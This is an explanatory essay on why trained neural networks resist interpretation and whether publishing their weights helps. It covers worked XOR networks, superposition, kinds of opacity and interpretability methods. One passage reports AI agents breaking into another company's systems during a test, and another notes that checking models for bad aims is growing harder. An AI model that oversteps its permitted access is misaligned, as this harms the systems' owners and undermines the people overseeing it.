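# Why trained neural networks are hard to interpret, and whether publishing their weights would change that

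## What weights are and what is disclosed when they are published

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps of arithmetic. Programmers design the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers that the steps multiply by and add. These numbers are the network's weights, and training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. Several developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, now let anyone download the weights of some of their models.

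A developer can read every weight in a trained neural network and still be unable to explain how it reaches a particular answer. People disagree about whether publishing the weights would help, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because "open" and "interpretable" each have several meanings. Those meanings are easier to tell apart when looking at a network small enough to read in full.

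### A network of nine numbers

The basic part of a network is the neuron, or unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe its arithmetic in two steps. Multiply each input by a weight and add up the products, together with one further number, the bias. Then apply a fixed, non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The simplest such function, and perhaps the commonest, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons stand in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. (People who talk of publishing a model's weights mean the biases too.)

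Exclusive-or is the rule of a staircase lamp with a switch at each end: the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it. Such a neuron in effect draws one straight line across the plane of possible inputs and answers 1 on one side of the line, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two hidden neurons are enough to get round this. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give a solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016):

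```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

Nine numbers specify this network, counting the zeros. The four weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons are all 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the two output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. Here are all four inputs:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
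| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

ReLU makes a difference only in the top row, where it changes the sum for h2 from −1 to 0.

Each part has a purpose that is easy to state. The activation h1 counts the inputs that are on. The activation h2 is above zero only when both are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. A reader can also work out what the network does with inputs outside the table, because the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, so inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1, and inputs of 3 and 0 give −1. These nine published numbers therefore explain the network's behaviour about as fully as anyone could ask.

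### What training leaves behind

But people picked those nine numbers by hand. Training works by gradient descent. It starts from random weights, runs the examples through the network, and computes a loss, which for exclusive-or can be the average squared gap between the outputs and the right answers. A method called backpropagation then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small step downhill,

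new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope),

and the cycle repeats. As Goodfellow and his co-authors admit, gradient descent would not usually arrive at whole numbers as tidy as theirs.

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained a network with the same nine-number layout but a different activation function, the sigmoid, which maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. For tens of thousands of rounds the loss stayed around 0.25, the score a network would get by answering one half to every input. After about 70,000 rounds it dropped. The weights into the hidden layer had become −6.05, −6.05, −4.23 and −4.24, the hidden biases 2.36 and 6.29, the output weights −8.68 and 8.46, and the output bias −3.94.

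Nobody would recognize exclusive-or in that list at a glance, but a few minutes with a calculator are enough to work it out. The first hidden neuron's activation is near 1 only when both inputs are 0, and the second's is near 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output is high when the second is high and the first is low, which happens when exactly one input is 1.

Yang and colleagues also searched for solutions by changing the weights at random and keeping any change that lowered the loss, and they print four more sets of nine numbers that work. The same kind of calculation shows that one of these follows a different procedure. One hidden neuron is active for "the second input without the first", the other for "the first without the second", and the output is high if either is active. The two networks give practically the same answers on the four inputs, so somebody could tell which procedure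 was running from the weights but not from the inputs and outputs alone.

That is a point in favour of publication, with two qualifications. A person had to supply the phrase "at least one, and not both" after trying the inputs, because it was not in the nine numbers. The numbers are also partly accidental, since they depend on where training started and when somebody stopped it. Yang and colleagues conclude that infinitely many sets of values solve the problem, and they observed the weights still drifting long after the outputs were correct.

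### What a weight file contains

A language model has similar ingredients but far more numbers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists the ingredients. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Embeddings turn each token into a row of numbers. These rows pass through a stack of blocks, each containing several large matrices, or tables, of weights, and the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training sets the values in the matrices. The architecture, which people design beforehand, determines how numbers move from one matrix to the next.

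The weight file consists of those matrices. Each one usually has a name that gives its place in the stack, such as its layer. Together with the architecture and the tokenizer, the file is enough to run the model on any text, record every activation, and train the model further.

The file does not include the text that the model trained on or the code that ran the training. It also has no labels saying what any neuron or weight is for, because no such labels exist. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain that the training examples specify only what the output layer should produce, not what the layers in between should do, which is why those are called hidden layers. Nobody decides what each part of a trained network does, whereas a programmer writing ordinary software has to make those decisions and often records them in comments.

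The number of weights is also an obstacle. At one number a second, a person would need about 32 years to read a billion weights, without doing any of the arithmetic. Trying every possible input and watching two neurons worked for the small trained network, but it can't be done for a language model because no one can list every text a user might type.

### Levels of disclosure

Developers can give outsiders more or less access to a model than publishing its weights would. At the closed end, outsiders use an application programming interface (API) to send text to a model running on the developer's machines and receive text back. Stoltz and colleagues, who tabulate model families by type of access, put Anthropic's Claude in this class. Researchers call this black-box access because they can study only the model's inputs and outputs.

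*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone may freely download and adapt. This gives researchers white-box access, meaning they can inspect and alter the weights and activations. One current example is DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it performs about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released five months earlier. So the question of whether publishing weights helps people understand neural networks applies to models not far behind the best closed ones.

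A few organisations also release their training materials. Stoltz and colleagues name the Allen Institute, which makes the OLMo models, and EleutherAI, which makes Pythia. With the training data and code, a researcher can study where a behaviour came from as well as what the finished model does.

The level of disclosure can differ between models from the same company. Google offers Gemma for download but keeps Gemini behind an API. OpenAI released GPT-OSS with open weights after long arguing for closed models. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats this shift as a sign of where the industry is going.

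Many people call all of this "open-source AI". The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, calls that term a misleading legacy and refers instead to degrees of openness, which depend on how many components the developer releases and under what licence. The criticism seems fair, because open-source software is released as code that programmers write and can read, while a weight file is the output of a training run. The closest counterpart to source code would be the training data and training code, which most open-weight developers do not release.

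Publication is also hard to undo. *Beyond the Binary* points out that developers cannot contain weights once they are published, and that other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing weights as a remedy for opacity is justified only if it improves understanding enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

How much understanding we gain from published weights depends on what counts as understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings. Three of them concern transparency, or knowing how a model works.

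The strictest of these is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. Anyone who can add and subtract can do this for the hand-made exclusive-or network, and can therefore predict and check any of its outputs. Not even an expert can do it for a large language model, because there are too many steps. Lipton points out that this problem is not specific to neural networks, since a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules also fails, and a compact network can be easier to follow than either.

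A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. An engineer looking for a fault would want this, as would a doctor who needs to know what counted towards a patient's score. It is hard to achieve even in simple models. *Black Box Medicine and Transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) borrows an example from Christoph Molnar, in which a model predicts house prices by adding up weighted factors. The weight for the number of rooms can be negative, which, read alone, wrongly suggests that adding rooms makes a house cheaper. The weight is negative because the model already counts the size of the house, so more rooms means smaller rooms, and buyers like large ones.

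Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who could read that part of the model would see that asthma lowered the score and would rightly be alarmed, but inspecting the weights would not reveal that the hospitals' treatment was the reason.

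Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on one solution, whatever the data. Deep learning has no such guarantee, even for the nine-number network. Yang and colleagues learned which learning rates work for it (between 0.002 and about 17.5) by running the training repeatedly, and which of the infinitely many solutions it reaches depends on the starting values. So the network is still opaque in this third sense, although anyone with a calculator can simulate it. This should matter to people who will retrain a model, or who must approve a system that its maker keeps retraining. Algorithmic transparency would be of little use to someone contesting a single decision. Published weights help least with this kind of transparency, because they are only the product of the training procedure.

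Lipton distinguishes all of these from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about an output without claiming to show how it was produced. A diagnostic program might justify calling a tumour malignant by displaying similar tumours from its records. He remarks that humans are interpretable only in this way, since they give reasons and nobody inspects their neurons. A patient or a loan applicant may need only this kind of explanation, provided it is true. Lipton thinks an explanation meant to let people contest a decision needs clear reasoning with falsifiable claims. He leaves open how anyone would prove that it was correct and not merely soothing.

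Whether a model is interpretable depends as much on the audience as on the purpose. Ordish and Hall stress that the same information can make a model interpretable to one observer but not to another. The word "interpretable" is close to meaningless without a specified audience and purpose, yet people arguing about open weights often use it without specifying either.

### Three sources of opacity

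A system is opaque when a person cannot work out why it gives the outputs it gives. Ordish and Hall use Jenna Burrell's 2016 scheme, in which opacity has three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds the information. The second is lack of technical training, which leaves most people unable to read the information even when they have it. The third is inherent in machine learning, and is the mismatch between optimisation over a vast number of dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. The trained exclusive-or network is a small example of this mismatch, because gradient descent lowered the loss and nothing in the loss favoured numbers that a person could read.

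Publishing weights clearly removes only secrecy, and most releases remove only part of it because the data and training code stay private. Publication does not teach people the mathematics they need, such as linear algebra, and it leaves the weights as numerous and unlabelled as before. It may help indirectly with the mismatch by letting many more trained people work on the problem, but that is a separate question. Ordish and Hall report that some participants in a roundtable disliked the term "black box" because they considered every model interpretable in principle to an observer with enough expertise and information.

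The field is divided among four views on whether publishing weights makes networks easier to interpret. The first is that models remain opaque after publication, since developers have always had the weights and still cannot explain their models. One possible reason is that networks represent more features than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis). The second is that publication makes interpretation possible, because the research that might explain a model requires its weights and activations, which outsiders can otherwise get only if the developer grants them access. The third, more ambitious view is that the weights are a program in an unfamiliar language, which researchers can reverse-engineer into algorithms people can follow. The fourth is that people who use AI systems, or live with their decisions, need something other than weights, such as reasons they can challenge or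 evidence of how a system was built and tested.

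## The view that publication leaves the opacity in place

People who expect little from publication can make their case in three lines:

1. The developers of a model have its weights.
2. They cannot explain how the model reaches its answers.
3. So having the weights is not enough to explain the model.

Publishing the weights would give outsiders at most what the developers already have, and usually less. The developers can also ask the people who ran the training. If they still cannot interpret the network, an outsider who downloads the weights should expect the same difficulty.

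### What the developers' ignorance proves

Developers have their models' weights, and the evidence that they still can't explain the models comes largely from their own statements. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in Geneva the same year that "we certainly have not solved interpretability", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at any precise level why it chooses one word over another. He borrowed an explanation from his co-founder Chris Olah, that people grow these systems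 more than they build them. Developers set the conditions for growth but cannot foresee the structure that results.

Later statements are much the same. Amodei repeated the point about growing in a further essay, which the web page *soup of numbers and operations* quotes. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. They quote Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing models, as writing in September 2026 that checking models for bad aims "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques. (Their column also has Altman saying that no one fully understands the consequences of AI. That is an admission about the effects of the technology, and people should not cite it as one about the insides of a model.)

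Some of these sources have an interest in emphasizing opacity. Amodei was recruiting for interpretability research and asking governments to support it, and If Anyone Builds It warns about the dangers of AI. But companies don't usually gain by telling customers that they don't understand their own product, and Amodei says that opacity keeps models out of some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires an explanation. The statements seem believable, but they aren't admissions of total ignorance. In the same essay, Amodei describes researchers tracing a model's steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The second premise is safer worded as "they cannot explain most of what the model does", and the conclusion has to be narrowed accordingly.

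The conclusion should also be limited to the present, because the premises establish only that people with the weights have not managed to explain the model so far. They do not establish that the weights lack anything an explanation would need. Scholars had clay tablets in Linear B, a script used to write Greek, for half a century before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. In 1940 it would have been correct to argue that having the tablets was not enough to read them, but a mistake to infer that nobody ever would.

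In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) objects to the term "black box" on similar grounds. A speaker at a university event had told the audience that AIs are black boxes which no one fully understands. Henry thinks this conflates two claims. One is that nobody can look inside, which is true of someone using an API but false of someone with the weights. The other is that nobody has finished understanding what is there, which he calls ordinary for a young field. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, because researchers can see all the weights but do not yet know what they mean.

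It is hard to judge how much to infer from "yet". Amodei said that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. He also gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Hubinger's remark, made about a year and a half later, suggests that the company is not close to that goal. But missing the target would be weak evidence that reliable detection is impossible. To argue that weights will stay opaque, permanently or for a long time, a sceptic has to point to something about the networks themselves.

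### Scale

Weights are hard to interpret because the effect of each one depends on others. Their number alone is not much of an obstacle, since a reader can look up one entry in a price list of a billion and ignore the rest. In the hand-made exclusive-or network, the output weight of −2 cancels the count of inputs only because other weights and a bias make h2 active when both inputs are on. If those changed, the same −2 would have a different effect. In a language model, the effect of every weight depends in this way on a great many others, in its own layer and in the layers before and after it.

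Making a model smaller does little to help a reader understand it. If a developer could delete 95% of the weights from a billion-weight model without harming its performance, fifty million would remain. A summary short enough to read would have to leave out most of what the model does.

Computers can do the reading instead, but then a person has to check what they report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a test. The outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning in English, but VandeHei and Allen report that there was so much evidence that the investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". So there can be too much material for people to read even when every line is legible, and a weight file has the further problem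 that nobody can read its lines as they would read English.

Still, programmers maintain modern operating systems even though no single person has read the whole of one. They can do this because other programmers divided the system into parts and gave each part a name and a job. A sceptic who relies on scale therefore also has to show that trained networks lack such parts, or that nobody can find them.

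### Parts without names

The objection that a neural network stores what it knows as numbers with no visible meaning is older than language models. *Reading Made-Up Minds* finds an early version in "The New Connectionism", the epilogue that Minsky and Papert, who proved the limits of a single neuron in 1969, added to the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons*. According to *reading perceptron book*, that edition reprinted the 1972 text with a new prologue and epilogue, which explained at length the lesson they thought readers had missed. On this view, learning was not special, since any computer can acquire behaviour that nobody programmed by hand, and people made so much of learning in neural networks because they could not imagine anyone writing the numbers.

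One reason why the numbers look meaningless is that many of them are arbitrary, and the exclusive-or network is small enough to show how. Its original form was:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

Swap the two hidden neurons, taking their output weights with them, and nothing changes except the order in which the lines appear. Next, use the fact that multiplying a sum by a positive number before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards: ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Anyone can therefore multiply all the numbers going into a hidden neuron by ten, provided they divide its output weight by ten. Doing that to the neuron that counts the inputs, and halving the numbers into the other neuron while doubling its output weight, gives:

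```
h1 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5)
h2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2)
y  = −4·h1 + 0.1·h2
```

With both inputs on, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 20, so y is −2 + 2 = 0, as it should be. The two networks also give the same output for every other input, including inputs such as 3 and 0, for which exclusive-or is not defined. But if we list the nine numbers of each network in the same order, the lists match only in the last place, the output bias, which is 0 in both.

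The neurons in a hidden layer of 512 can be arranged in 512 × 511 × … × 1 orders, which is more than 10^1166, and the network computes the same function in every one. Rescaling the weights gives infinitely many more equivalent versions if the neurons use ReLU. It doesn't work for the sigmoid function that Yang and colleagues used, although their neurons could also be reordered. A neuron's position in its layer therefore means nothing, and the size of a single weight, read alone, means very little. Comparing two models' files number by number can't show whether the models work in the same way.

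The reply is that relabelling does not stop a reader from understanding the network. If someone replaced all the variable names in a program with random letters, the program would run as before, and a patient reader could still work out what each variable was for from what the program did with it. Likewise, the rearranged network still has one neuron that counts the inputs and one that is active only when the sum exceeds 1, and a reader can find them by the same reasoning as before. The 10^1166 orderings all describe the same network, so a reader needs to understand only one of them.

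*Reading Made-Up Minds* makes a similar point about compiled programs, the strings of numbers into which a computer translates programmers' code. These look just as meaningless in an editor, yet no one concludes that software is impossible to understand. The essay accepts half of the old objection, that nobody can write a network's weights by hand, but says people wrongly inferred from this that nobody can understand them. That seems right, and it refutes the argument from symmetry, at least when that argument is offered on its own.

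The lack of grouping is more serious than the lack of names. Programmers divide their code into functions, and much of that division survives compilation. The only divisions in a weight file are the architecture's layers and matrices, and nothing marks which neurons within a layer work together on, say, grammar or arithmetic.

The problem may be worse than the groups being unmarked. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers looking for the groups found that models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of one task, with no apparent reason. Some models contain several separate clusters of components that all do the same thing. Researchers have also had strong evidence that a model stored a fact in one place, and were then able to edit that fact by altering a different place. When they switched off part of a model, other parts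 sometimes changed their behaviour and took over its work. This makes it harder to learn what a part does by removing it and watching what goes wrong, because nothing may go wrong.

### More features than neurons

Early work on networks that classify pictures gave researchers some hope that they could interpret neurons one at a time. Amodei recalls that they found a neuron for wheels and another for cars, and even worked out that the car neuron relied on detecting wheels underneath. When he and his colleagues studied language models, a few neurons were that clear, but the great majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts.

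The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being about wheels. In a layer of two neurons, the two activations fix a point on a plane. A feature's direction is an arrow on that plane, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves along the arrow. If the arrows of two features are at right angles, each feature can vary without affecting the other. But a plane has room for only two arrows at right angles, so a network with five features to represent and only two neurons must either leave three out or let the arrows overlap.

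*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports how training resolves this choice in very small networks. When the features were not sparse, meaning they were often present, the network represented the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and did not represent the other three. As the features became rarer, the network began to represent more of them than it had dimensions, until all five had arrows, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

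In a regular pentagon neighbouring arrows are 360 ÷ 5 = 72 degrees apart, and arrows that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart. Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon, and let each arrow have length 1. A later layer can estimate how strongly a feature is present by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow:

reading of A = strength of A + the sum, over the other features, of (strength × cosine of the angle to A).

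*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the terms after the first one cross-talk. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and that of 144 degrees is −0.81, which gives these readings for features present at full strength:

| Present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
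| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A layer with a bias and a ReLU can remove much of this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. When only A is present, only A's reading stays above zero. When A and its neighbour B are present, both readings are 1.00 and the others are zero. The method fails when A and C are present, because both of their readings become zero and the only positive reading is B's, even though B is absent.

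Whether the pentagon is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, two or more will occur together in about one input in a thousand, and only some of those coincidences do damage. A network that kept two features and ignored three would miss something in about three inputs out of a hundred, which is about thirty times as often as features coincide. If instead each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon is a poor choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* reaches the same conclusion for larger numbers of features, which is that common and important features tend to get clean directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm.

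This makes the weights hard to interpret. If the pentagon is turned so that A's arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron is fully active for A and partly active for B and E. Someone trying to name the neuron by what activates it will find three things that may be unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The ten numbers that specify the five arrows also come without any note that there are five features to look for. *Toy Models of Superposition* adds that small networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them, and hypothesizes that real networks noisily imitate much larger networks in which few neurons are active at once. If that is correct, the neurons worth naming belong to the larger, imaginary network, while the published file describes the smaller one.

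*Reading Made-Up Minds* answers that superposition hides features without destroying them. It compares superposition to several sharp photographs exposed on one negative, which someone with the right method could separate. This is mostly true of the pentagon, but it fails when A and C are both fully present, because the two neurons then have exactly the activations that B alone would produce at a strength of 0.62. No method could tell the two cases apart from those activations. But features must be rare for superposition to arise, so A and C would seldom be present together.

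Separating the features in practice is slow. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features. Amodei reports that his company found over 30 million features this way in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and suspects that even a small model may have a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%. These methods work on activations, which researchers get by running text through the model, so the file by itself is only a starting point. The pentagon result is secure, but the idea that superposition accounts for the muddle in large models is still a hypothesis, and it was challenged in 2026.

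### Access to the training

If a developer releases the data and training code as well as the weights, anyone with enough computers could repeat the training and record every weight at every step. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) argues that even then, people could not understand why training produced that network.

Stein and Raidl build on a distinction between two kinds of opacity, which Søgaard (2023) called inference-opacity and training-opacity. A network has inference-opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training-opacity if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Stein and Raidl prefer the term "learning opacity" and widen it to cover anything puzzling about how the weights change during training. One example is grokking, in which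 a network suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers still argue about the causes of grokking, even though laboratories have complete records of such training runs.

Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as weather and animal populations. One is that small differences at the start can grow. In a one-line formula for population growth, *x* becomes 4*x*(1 − *x*) at each step. A starting value of 0.51 gives a tenth value of 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996. The whole rule is visible, yet hardly anyone could guess its results without working through the steps. For networks, they cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing only the range of the random starting weights altered the error on new examples by as much as 12%. In experiments by He and colleagues,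 one way of choosing the starting weights led to a working network and another never did.

The second property is feedback. The slope that training uses to adjust one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and changing that weight alters the slopes for the rest at the next step. Stein and Raidl suspect that this is why nobody has a manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers instead train networks repeatedly and look for patterns in the results. This carries the usual risks, such as experiments designed to favour the method being promoted and findings that others fail to reproduce.

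Training is also sensitive to the data, including the order of the examples. The most striking case they give is from Koh and Liang, who changed one training image too slightly for a person to notice. Training on the altered set reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Someone could study both training sets by eye without realizing that they would produce different networks.

From this, Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from limited access, and that some of it may be irreducible, because a training method without these properties would be a different method. The first conclusion is well supported. It applies the argument from developers' ignorance to training, with better evidence, since nobody has fuller access to a training run than the people who can repeat it.

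The word "irreducible" is more doubtful. The evidence shows that researchers cannot foresee the details, but people understand many things without being able to do that. Stein and Raidl themselves mention the ecologists' model of predators and prey, which describes how the two populations rise and fall without tracking individual hunts. They suggest that researchers might look for a similarly coarse description of training.

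One can also understand a network without knowing how it came about. Suppose the random starting weights of Yang and colleagues' network had happened to equal the values it reached after 70,000 rounds. There would have been no training to explain, and a reader with a calculator would have understood the network just as well. So learning opacity is only a weak reason to think that nobody will ever explain what a published model does, although Stein and Raidl expect that progress on learning would help with that too.

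### A worm and a microprocessor

In 1986, researchers published a complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Henry notes that people still argue about what the wiring does and why. This makes it hard to be confident that publishing a language model's several hundred billion weights would settle how the model works.

The comparison slightly understates what a weight file provides. The map of the worm showed which neurons were connected, but it gave no reliable measure of how strongly one neuron affected another, or even whether the effect was excitatory or inhibitory. A weight file has the exact strength and sign of every connection. The rule each artificial neuron applies to its inputs is also known, whereas biologists had to investigate how the worm's neurons responded to their inputs cell by cell.

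Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a comparison without that weakness in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a simple chip from early home computers and games consoles, transistor by transistor while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip. In one test, they disabled one transistor at a time to see which games would no longer run, and found some transistors that only one of the games needed. These transistors perform general operations that the games use differently, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, which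 engineers already knew.

Defenders of interpretability reply that a network, unlike a wiring diagram, is something people can run, copy and alter exactly. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers record the activations of certain components while a model processes one prompt, insert them while it processes another, and see what changes. *Reading Made-Up Minds* contrasts this with studying a human judge. Researchers can run a model again on the same case with only the defendant's name changed, but a judge would remember the first hearing.

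This answers the worm example well, because no biologist can make a thousand identical copies of one animal, change a single connection in each, and start them all from the same instant. It answers the microprocessor example less well, because Jonas and Kording could do all of this to their simulated chip and their methods still misled them. Perfect experimental control made results easy to gather but did not help them identify which results mattered. However, the 6502 is thoroughly understood, so the trouble lay with the methods rather than the chip. But engineers designed that chip in parts that people could follow, and nobody designed a language model that way. Researchers can find out whether training produces such parts anyway only by experimenting on the insides of models, which requires the weights.

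## The view that publication is what makes interpretation possible

People who want developers to publish weights for the sake of interpretability argue that nobody can explain a model's workings without them, and that the people who succeed may well not work for the developer. They can still agree that having the weights is not enough. The decipherment of Linear B, an ancient script, gives some support to the idea that outsiders may succeed. Arthur Evans dug up the first large find of tablets at Knossos in 1900 but published only a small part of it before he died in 1941. Michael Ventris, the architect who deciphered the script, relied heavily on tablets from Pylos that Emmett Bennett had published the year before the decipherment.

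Outsiders may have time that a developer lacks. Companies retire models once they have better ones to sell, whereas a doctoral student can spend four years on a model that hardly anyone uses. Outsiders also want to know different things. A linguist may care how a model handles subordinate clauses, which no company needs to understand in order to sell it. And a developer that checks its own claims has an obvious conflict of interest. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count independent scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, because outside researchers can look for gaps between what a developer claims and what its model does. (Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself.)

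### What researchers can do with the weights

Recording activations is the simplest thing that an API does not allow. The hand-made exclusive-or network outputs 0 both when its two inputs are off and when they are on, so the two cases look identical from outside. But the hidden activations h1 and h2 are both 0 in the first case, and 2 and 1 in the second, where the network has counted the inputs and then cancelled the count. A researcher could use the same method to check whether a language model that gives a false answer had represented the true one in an earlier layer, and so did not simply lack the knowledge.

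Someone with the weights can also compute gradients. Backpropagation, which computes the slopes used in training, can also compute the slope of an output with respect to each part of the input. If a model recommends rejecting a loan application, a researcher who wants to find which words counted most against the applicant can get slopes for all of them with one backward pass through the network. Through an API, the researcher would have to change the words one at a time and would often see only whether the text of the answer changed.

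Slopes are only reliable for small changes, though. When the exclusive-or network's inputs are 0.4 and 0.2, its output is 0.6. The slope for the first input is 1, so if it stayed constant, adding 1 to that input would raise the output to 1.6. Instead the output falls to 0.4, because the inputs now add up to more than 1 and h2 starts to lower the output.

Researchers can learn what a part does more directly by altering it and running the network again. With h2 fixed at zero, the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the network counts the 1s in its input instead of computing exclusive-or. This shows that h2 brings the output down to 0 when both inputs are 1. In a language model, a researcher could test whether the neurons that add "3 + 4" also add "three and four" by switching off those that matter for the first and checking whether the model can still do the second. The result would need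 careful interpretation, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one. An API user cannot run this experiment because it requires switching off individual neurons.

Some questions require two versions of a model. Tse and colleagues warn that further training on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers need the weights from before and after to find out whether the training damaged the model's ability to recognise a dangerous request or only the connection between recognising one and refusing it. This comparison is easier than one between two unrelated models, whose neurons may be in any order. Further training starts from the existing weights, so a neuron normally keeps its place, and anyone with both files can subtract one from the other to see which weights changed most.

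To compare two models with different designs, researchers can train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes both models' activations with one dictionary of features. They then look for features that only one model uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this only as a first step in finding differences that nobody had thought to test for, because researchers must still check each candidate by other means.

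Publishing the weights also lets one group check another's work. If a laboratory reports that a few particular neurons handle negation, a second laboratory can download the same weights and test the claim with its own sentences.

### Which questions need more than weights

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out what researchers can validly conclude from closed and open-weight models. They see three problems with closed models.

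One argument for publishing weights is that a closed model may change under the same name. Supporters cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from others. Scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 part of the test, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

A company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model behind its chatbot. When the chatbot gets a sum right, a researcher therefore cannot tell whether the model did the arithmetic.

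The remaining problem is that a model's written output reveals too little about the probabilities behind it. In one of their examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something instead. She could use leaves but not water, yet the word a model is most likely to write may be neither, so its output may not show which of the two it rates as more probable. With an open-weight model, a researcher can see the probability of each word. Asking a chatbot to state the probabilities is no substitute, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computed.

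Their conclusions, slightly reworded, are these:

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Obtain an answer that people can verify, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle | Enough |
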